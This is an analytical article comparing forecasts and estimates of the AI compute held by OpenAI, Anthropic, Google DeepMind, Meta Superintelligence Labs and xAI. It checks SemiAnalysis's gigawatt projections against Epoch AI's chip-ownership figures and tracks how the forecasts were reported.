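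The usual gigawatt figure for Anthropic's contracts comes from the news outlet The Information, which added up announced deals and found that Anthropic had signed at least 14.8 GW in eleven months, including 11 GW with Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026), a report by an environmental group, matches only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's contracts to particular sites and projects that this capacity will be online in 2028.

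### 30% of new compute in 2026, 40 to 50% in 2027

Patel said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and would take 40 to 50% in 2027, based on contracts already signed. He estimated that the world would add roughly 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028.

To account for 30% of the 30 GW, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to add 9 GW. They began the year with a combined 3.3 GW, so they would finish with about 12.3 GW, or just over 6 GW each. If each only just passes 5 GW, their share would be about 22%. For the 2026 claim to hold, both labs would have to finish at or above the top of Patel's March range, which is plausible for OpenAI but less so for Anthropic.

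The claim for 2027 is much harder to support. The middle of Patel's range, 45% of 50 GW, is 22.5 GW. Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, projects that Anthropic will grow from 5 to 9.5 GW during the year. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW, OpenAI would add about 6.5 GW. Together the two labs would add 11 GW, less than half of the 22.5 GW. Adding the full 22.5 GW would bring them to about 33 GW by the end of 2027, but OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030.

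Newer deals narrow the gap. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, indicated in September that Anthropic would need 5 GW from it in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). If Anthropic adds 9 GW in 2027, twice Measured AI's figure, the two labs would together add 15.5 GW. Counting the clouds' sales of their models would raise that to about 19 GW, or 39% of 50 GW. So on generous assumptions, the labs could roughly reach Patel's lower bound. But Anthropic would then have 14 GW at the end of 2027, and Better Data Center Project could match at most 9.6 GW to sites.

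Delays make the generous case less likely. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both labs were looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were lagging. One gigawatt would require 33 to 50 such sites.

### Will the world add 25 GW or 50?

The shares also depend on how much everyone else builds. On the *All-In* podcast in October, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter guessed 25 GW for 2027, compared with SemiAnalysis's 43 GW. SemiAnalysis says he called his figure a hunch. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues said that most of the 40 campuses in their pictures (over 24 GW) were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. They argued for more than 50 GW, which they say is about as much data centre capacity as the world had built up to 2024.

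They also pointed to slightly under $1 trillion of data centre leases that tenants had signed in 2026 and could not cancel. (The article's subtitle gives $1.3 trillion.) The leases show that tenants are committed, though many of the leases are for buildings that will open after 2027.

The pictures are good evidence against Gerstner's claim if he meant buildings. They are weaker evidence about working compute, because SemiAnalysis itself warns that memory and logic chips may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, which could leave finished buildings partly empty. Gerstner's number would support Patel's, because the 11 GW in the labs' reported plans is 44% of 25 GW but only 22% of 50 GW. This holds only if the labs' projects avoid the delays that hold back everyone else's.

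### Most of the usable compute by the end of 2028

Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028 if the trend continues. He argues that they can outbid everyone else. Renting a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt. Patel says a company that rents the same chips to run a free Chinese model such as Kimi can also cover its costs, but it earns much less and so can't pay as much. He expects companies that earn less from their own compute to rent it to the labs, as SpaceX already does.

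Patel also says the newest chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation. A lab that buys half of the new gigawatts therefore gets more than half of the world's performance, because most of the older, weaker capacity belongs to others.

This helps less than it appears to, because rivals buy the new chips too. If chips installed before 2026 are excluded, Patel's numbers have the world adding 150 GW from 2026 to 2028, with the labs taking 9 GW in 2026 and 22.5 GW in 2027. To hold half of the 150 GW, the labs would need 43.5 of the 70 GW added in 2028, or 62%. If they add only 11 GW in 2027, they would need 79%. Better chips in 2028 would lower these percentages somewhat, but never below half. Patel's conclusion therefore requires the labs' share to keep rising steeply after 2027.

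He doubts it can do so at today's prices. To get 70 to 80% of new compute in 2028, he said, the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell that much. He also worried about models the labs finish but don't release. In August OpenAI was holding back Astra and had stopped some training for two weeks, and Anthropic was withholding a successor to its Mythos model. If regulation or caution keeps the best models private, revenue per megawatt stalls and the labs lose their advantage in bidding. OpenAI has since released an Astra model, which weakens that example but not his general point.

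Financing is another possible limit. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The amended prospectus is consistent with this for the next year, because Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $214 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments by September 2027. Nearly all the rest falls later, in the period when Patel expects the labs to take over the market.

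The most quoted number from the interview, 100 GW for the two labs by the end of 2028, came from Dwarkesh Patel, who assumed that each lab's capacity would keep tripling, from 2 GW to 6, 18 and 54. Dylan Patel replied that this "may be a little difficult" and later called it a very aggressive goal. His own figures give a total of 84 to 91 GW, if the labs had 35 GW at the end of 2027 and took 70 to 80% of the next 70 GW. Dylan Patel's own forecast, made in July, is that they will together exceed 100 GW by 2030, according to 龙's *推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

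In May, Epoch AI described a similar but slower rise in their share. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own. Their share doubles to 40% after two and a half years, in late 2028, and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and expects the labs' growth to slow as they run out of others' compute to take over, unless the whole industry builds faster.

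### How the forecasts spread

Patel's caveats soon disappeared from accounts of his estimates. The title of the August interview says the two labs will own most of the world's compute by 2028, without an "if". Wallstreetcn's first report, 许's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies"), presented both the 70 to 80% share and the 100 GW as Patel's predictions. It also moved his starting figures from the beginning of 2026 to the beginning of 2024, and the 40 to 50% share from 2027 to 2025. 华尔街见闻's shorter version, under the same title, kept the 30, 50 and 70 GW figures but presented Patel's rough assumptions as a schedule.

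Researchers have cited Patel's year-end forecast more widely than his other estimates. Epoch AI wrote in May that "some third parties" expected each lab to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and used that range to suggest that their compute would grow about fourfold in a year. Patel had given the same range for Anthropic in March, so the match is not evidence of a second, independent estimate.

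## Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) get most of their compute from their parent companies, which don't publish the amounts. Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and maps, and rents many to cloud customers, some of which compete with DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) points out that a large part of Google's compute is unavailable to DeepMind for this reason. Meta also uses its chips for recommender systems, which select the posts and advertisements people see. An analyst who has counted a parent company's chips still has to estimate the lab's share, which satellite images don't show.

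### The GPU-rich and the GPU-poor

SemiAnalysis's best-known article about Google appeared in August 2023, a few months before the first Gemini model. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world. They forecast that it would exceed GPT-4's training compute by five times by the end of the year and by 20 times by the end of 2024. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the opening, also titled *Google Gemini Eats The World*, has 100 times instead of 20, so SemiAnalysis probably lowered the figure after publication.

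The article called the handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips "GPU-rich". It called start-ups and open-source researchers "GPU-poor", along with well-known companies such as Hugging Face, Databricks and Together. The press quickly picked up the labels, for example in Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly attacked the post, according to the podcast Latent Space, which titled its own interview with Patel "That Semianalysis Guy". Altman had a business reason to object, because Patel and Nishball reported that top researchers were choosing employers partly by how many GPUs they would get.

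The article's chart compared the chips that Google and OpenAI were adding each quarter. It assumed that OpenAI's GPUs would quadruple in two years. For Google, it counted only the new TPUv5 and left out older TPUs, a cheaper version of the TPUv5 and all of Google's GPUs. These omissions made it a cautious estimate of Google's fleet, but it didn't subtract chips that DeepMind would never use.

The fivefold forecast seems to have failed. In 2024 SemiAnalysis itself wrote that Gemini Ultra's training compute was "of similar magnitude or even higher" than GPT-4's, and blamed an inferior architecture for the model's results. The forecast of a large fleet held up better. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 960,000 working H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 2.5 times OpenAI's 384,000. But it estimates that DeepMind had only 420,000 of them, about as many as OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 214,000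 to 775,000.

### Training across several campuses

Single-site estimates, by contrast, understate Google's compute. When a lab trains a large model, the chips work on separate batches of data and then combine their results before starting the next batch. Long distances delay every exchange, so labs usually keep a training run at one site. But Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024).

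SemiAnalysis described two regions where Google was connecting its campuses. In Iowa and Nebraska, three sites lie about 15 miles from each other and a fourth is about 50 miles away. SemiAnalysis estimated more than 500 MW at two of these sites in 2023 and expected all four to form a gigawatt cluster by 2026. It expected three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach another gigawatt by the end of 2025. These figures cover whole campuses, and much of the Council Bluffs site in Iowa runs traditional workloads, according to the article. SemiAnalysis says only that it believes one building there holds a vast number of TPUs.

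Whether Google or xAI was ahead in 2024 depends on whether one compares single sites or regions. Epoch AI lists Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska as the largest single site in August, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus 1 overtook it three weeks later with 100,000. But Papillion was one of four campuses that Google was linking, while Colossus 1 was nearly all of xAI's compute.

SemiAnalysis knew that Google didn't fit a ranking of single clusters. In the September 2025 article on Colossus 2, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest working cluster "setting apart Google". According to the caption of their chart, Google's figures are available in the paid model. Readers without it could see xAI passing Meta and Anthropic, but not how any of the three compared with Google.

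### Google's TPU fleet and its cost

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its Nvidia chips to another 1.2 million. In its work on chip ownership, Epoch AI says Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. The newer ones are much faster, so the 2025 deliveries added about three times as much compute as all the TPUs Epoch AI counts up to the end of 2024.

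TPUs also cost Google less than Nvidia's chips would. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than a GB200. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, so the saving per unit of peak speed is about 38%. Google buys the chips through Broadcom, whose margin is much smaller than Nvidia's. Comparing Google's and Meta's capex will therefore tend to understate Google's compute.

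Outside customers save less because Google adds its own margin. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that renting Ironwood could cost them up to 30% less than renting a GB200. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis compared the cost of running trained models at the same speed for each user. Ironwood cost $0.181 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), 19% less than Nvidia's B200 and 34% less than the B300.

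According to Patel and colleagues, Google's main bottleneck in 2025 was power, and the company could take up to three years to agree terms with a new data centre supplier. Google got around this delay by guaranteeing the rent of smaller firms such as Fluidstack, which then housed additional TPUs for Anthropic rather than DeepMind.

### Does DeepMind's training get 40%?

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's total compute. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Epoch AI finds the SemiAnalysis estimate hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figures.

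DeepMind's training must use the half of Google's compute that is outside the cloud business. SemiAnalysis notes that Google Cloud's results exclude DeepMind's training costs. If training took 40% of Google's total compute, it would use four fifths of that half, leaving 10% of the total for the Gemini chatbot, AI answers in search, advertising models and everything else. Epoch AI thinks consumer use of Gemini could easily push DeepMind's total above half of Google's compute, which would leave nothing for the other products.

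The two figures may measure different things. Google hasn't made clear whether it measures the split of its compute by power, cost or speed, and SemiAnalysis may have counted some experiments or products as training that Google counts elsewhere. But if the figures do measure the same thing, 40% is too high.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 57% of the compute Google keeps and 35% of the half that goes to Google Cloud, instead of using the 40% directly. It includes a cloud share because businesses also use Gemini through Google Cloud. Together these come to 46% of Google's working chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 90% interval for the share runs from 32% to 67%, and Epoch AI says it relied on significant guesswork.

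DeepMind's rank depends on this share. At 32%, it would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic. If SemiAnalysis is right that 40% goes to training and Epoch AI is right about businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind would have almost 2 million, more than OpenAI, even without counting the compute used for the consumer chatbot.

The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, offer a partial check. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", most of it shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind pays less than $1 an hour, or $8,700 a year, for each H100-equivalent. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, that half would pay for about a million H100-equivalents, or 28% of Google's working chips. This also suggests that Google uses less than 40% of its compute for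 research and training, though Epoch AI's price is based partly on SemiAnalysis's estimates of TPU costs.

### Selling TPUs to DeepMind's rivals

Since 2025 Google has sold TPUs outright as well as renting them. On August 5, 2026, it replaced DeepMind's leadership. Two days later, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argued that Google Cloud Platform (GCP) had won the internal contest for compute. They estimated that Anthropic is buying more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands it rents. They expected Google Cloud to be earning over $73 billion a year from third-party AI by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. Gemini's annualised revenue was $12 billion.

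Kan and colleagues concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of leading again. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, so the prediction looks too absolute.

Other reporting supports their claim that researchers were short of chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* relays a Bloomberg report that teams inside DeepMind were competing for TPUs while Google sold capacity to Anthropic and Meta. The evidence so far also supports the revenue forecast. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, though TPU sales inflate that rate because Google books the full price of the hardware.

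DeepMind's compute may well be growing despite both facts, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's are growing faster. Some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs for 2026, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20% of that year's production. That would leave Google at least 3.2 million, up from the 2 million it received in 2025. Google rents many of those to outside customers, but it expected the cloud business's share of its compute to rise only slightly.

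Google disputes the argument. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that DeepMind's frontier research gets first claim on compute, even if this limits cloud sales. Logan Kilpatrick, who has led developer products for Gemini, called the SemiAnalysis article "such a superficial take" in a post addressed to the firm. Even with first claim, DeepMind could still get a smaller share of compute than in 2025.

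### Meta's tents, Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its lab competes for chips mainly with advertising and recommendations. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, July 2025) reported that Meta had started putting GPU clusters in tents to save time. The tents are light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no diesel backup. SemiAnalysis thought Meta might have to stop some work in them on the hottest summer days.

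The article also described two much larger projects. Prometheus, in Ohio, would be a 1 GW cluster spread across Meta-owned and leased buildings, with two 200 MW gas plants to supplement the grid. Hyperion, in Louisiana, would have over 1.5 GW of IT power in its first phase and become the world's largest individual campus by the end of 2027. In TBPN's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025), Eliahou Ontiveros said he expected Prometheus to reach 1 GW by the end of 2026, compared with about 880 MW for OpenAI's Stargate.

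Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then used the report to promote his lab. In a post quoted in Blocks and Files' *Meta superintelligence push to drive huge demand for storage*, he wrote that SemiAnalysis had reported that Meta was "on track to be the first lab" with a cluster above 1 GW. He added that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and that Hyperion could grow to 5 GW over several years. His post confirms the projects, but it's weak support for the claim that Meta will be first, because he cited SemiAnalysis for it. SemiAnalysis had learned the name Prometheus from people inside Meta.

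*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prometheus was partly running by July 2026. Its planned size had grown from about 1 GW to more than 3 GW. It consists of 27 data centres on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 km of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Whether Prometheus reaches a gigawatt before Colossus 2 or New Carlisle therefore depends partly on whether six campuses count as one cluster.

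Kan and colleagues counted five Meta projects of at least 1 GW each: Prometheus, Hyperion, and one each in Texas, Iowa and Indiana. At Hyperion, Meta had 1.5 GW under construction, in three buildings of 400 MW and three of 100 MW. It had leased 1 GW in Iowa, where capacity under construction rose from zero to 1 GW in a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) named Meta as the user of a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which is probably the same site, but marked the attribution as speculative. It also cut its projection for the campus from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

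### How much of Meta's compute goes to its lab

SemiAnalysis estimates in its paid model that Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) got roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, which would leave a similar share, 40 to 50%, for everything else.

Meta's own statements are too vague to test this. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capex would support its core business rather than generative AI. The lab could still get more than half of the AI spending, because Meta's capex also pays for things other than AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of capex goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If all the non-AI spending (30% of capex) belongs to the core business, recommenders get the other 21%. That is 30% of the AI spending, so the lab could have the remaining 70%.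 Zuckerberg later promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which can't be turned into a total without knowing how many researchers he meant.

Epoch AI estimates that MSL has 52% of Meta's 1.72 million working H100-equivalents, with an interval from 33% to 81%. Adding about 90,000 for rented chips brings its estimate to 1.0 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies slightly less because it covers only additions to the fleet. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's working fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and half of that is 0.58 million. Adding the rented chips and Epoch AI's 0.25 million for the lab at the end of 2024 gives 0.92 million. But SemiAnalysis attributes only a very small share of Meta's 2024 compute to the lab, which would reduce the total to around 0.7 million, not much more than xAI had.

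The split could change quickly. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart reported in *Meta Compute* (July 2026) that Meta had contracted for over 5 GW in six months, not counting its own construction. They divided Meta's capacity into MSL, other AI and non-AI, and said most of the new capacity was still going to MSL. Other AI was also growing fast in 2026, and they expected Meta to rent some capacity to outside customers on terms like SpaceX's. At $50 billion per gigawatt-year, renting out 200 MW would bring in $10 billion a year.

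SemiAnalysis harshly criticizes Google for renting out compute but sees it as an advantage for Meta, because the contract terms would differ. Google has committed its TPUs to Anthropic under a multi-year contract. A contract like SpaceX's would let Meta take its chips back with 90 days' notice if MSL needed them. Kan and colleagues say they would become much less optimistic about MSL if Meta signed a long contract without that right.

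They also forecast that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. A month later, Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic would each have more than 5 GW by then. Meta's working fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.8 GW, assuming Epoch AI's efficiency figure for Nvidia chips, so it would have to nearly triple in a year to match them. That is possible, but much of the capacity in SemiAnalysis's pictures was still under construction in July.

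The forecast covers all of Meta's AI, including advertising. Kan and colleagues add that even if they counted only a few well-known sites as MSL's, its training compute would be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This is plausible because OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. MSL has far fewer customers, so it could match OpenAI in training with a much smaller total.

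### Epoch AI's ranking of the five labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the five labs' compute at the end of 2025. The table uses the values from the explorer's methodology, where xAI's figure is slightly higher than in the announcement, and also lists the parent companies' fleets. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Parent's working chips | All chips parent owns |
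|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.42 | 4.98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | – | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.72 | 2.31 |
| xAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | – | – |

Whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute is close to a toss-up. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's. If the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), DeepMind had a bit less than a 40% chance of being ahead. Meta's interval overlaps the other four, so Meta could plausibly have ranked anywhere from second to fifth, although Epoch AI thinks it probably wasn't first.

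Anthropic's interval also overlaps with OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had less compute. The intervals don't reflect, for example, that OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. xAI's interval overlaps only with Meta's, so xAI was probably fifth.

If all of the parent companies' working chips are counted, not just those their AI labs use, Google is far ahead with 3.42 million. Meta rises to 1.72 million, about the same as OpenAI. Including chips awaiting installation brings Meta to 2.31 million, more than OpenAI. These comparisons count some hardware twice, because Google's total includes TPUs and GPUs that Anthropic rents. They also favour companies that own their chips, since OpenAI's suppliers own far more chips than OpenAI uses.

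Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis most for the two labs whose parent companies disclose the least. For DeepMind, it uses the 40% estimate as evidence of the lab's share and SemiAnalysis's TPU costs to interpret Alphabet's research spending. For Meta, its median estimate of the lab's share is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate of half, and it uses SemiAnalysis's rental prices to convert Meta's cloud spending into a number of chips. It also uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies for Nvidia servers, which raises its count of Google's and Meta's Nvidia chips by about 3 to 6%.

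The other three estimates depend mainly on company documents, so an error in SemiAnalysis's view of Google or Meta could affect Epoch AI's ranking, mainly in second and fourth place. Epoch AI's intervals for those two labs are wide enough to allow for a fairly large error.
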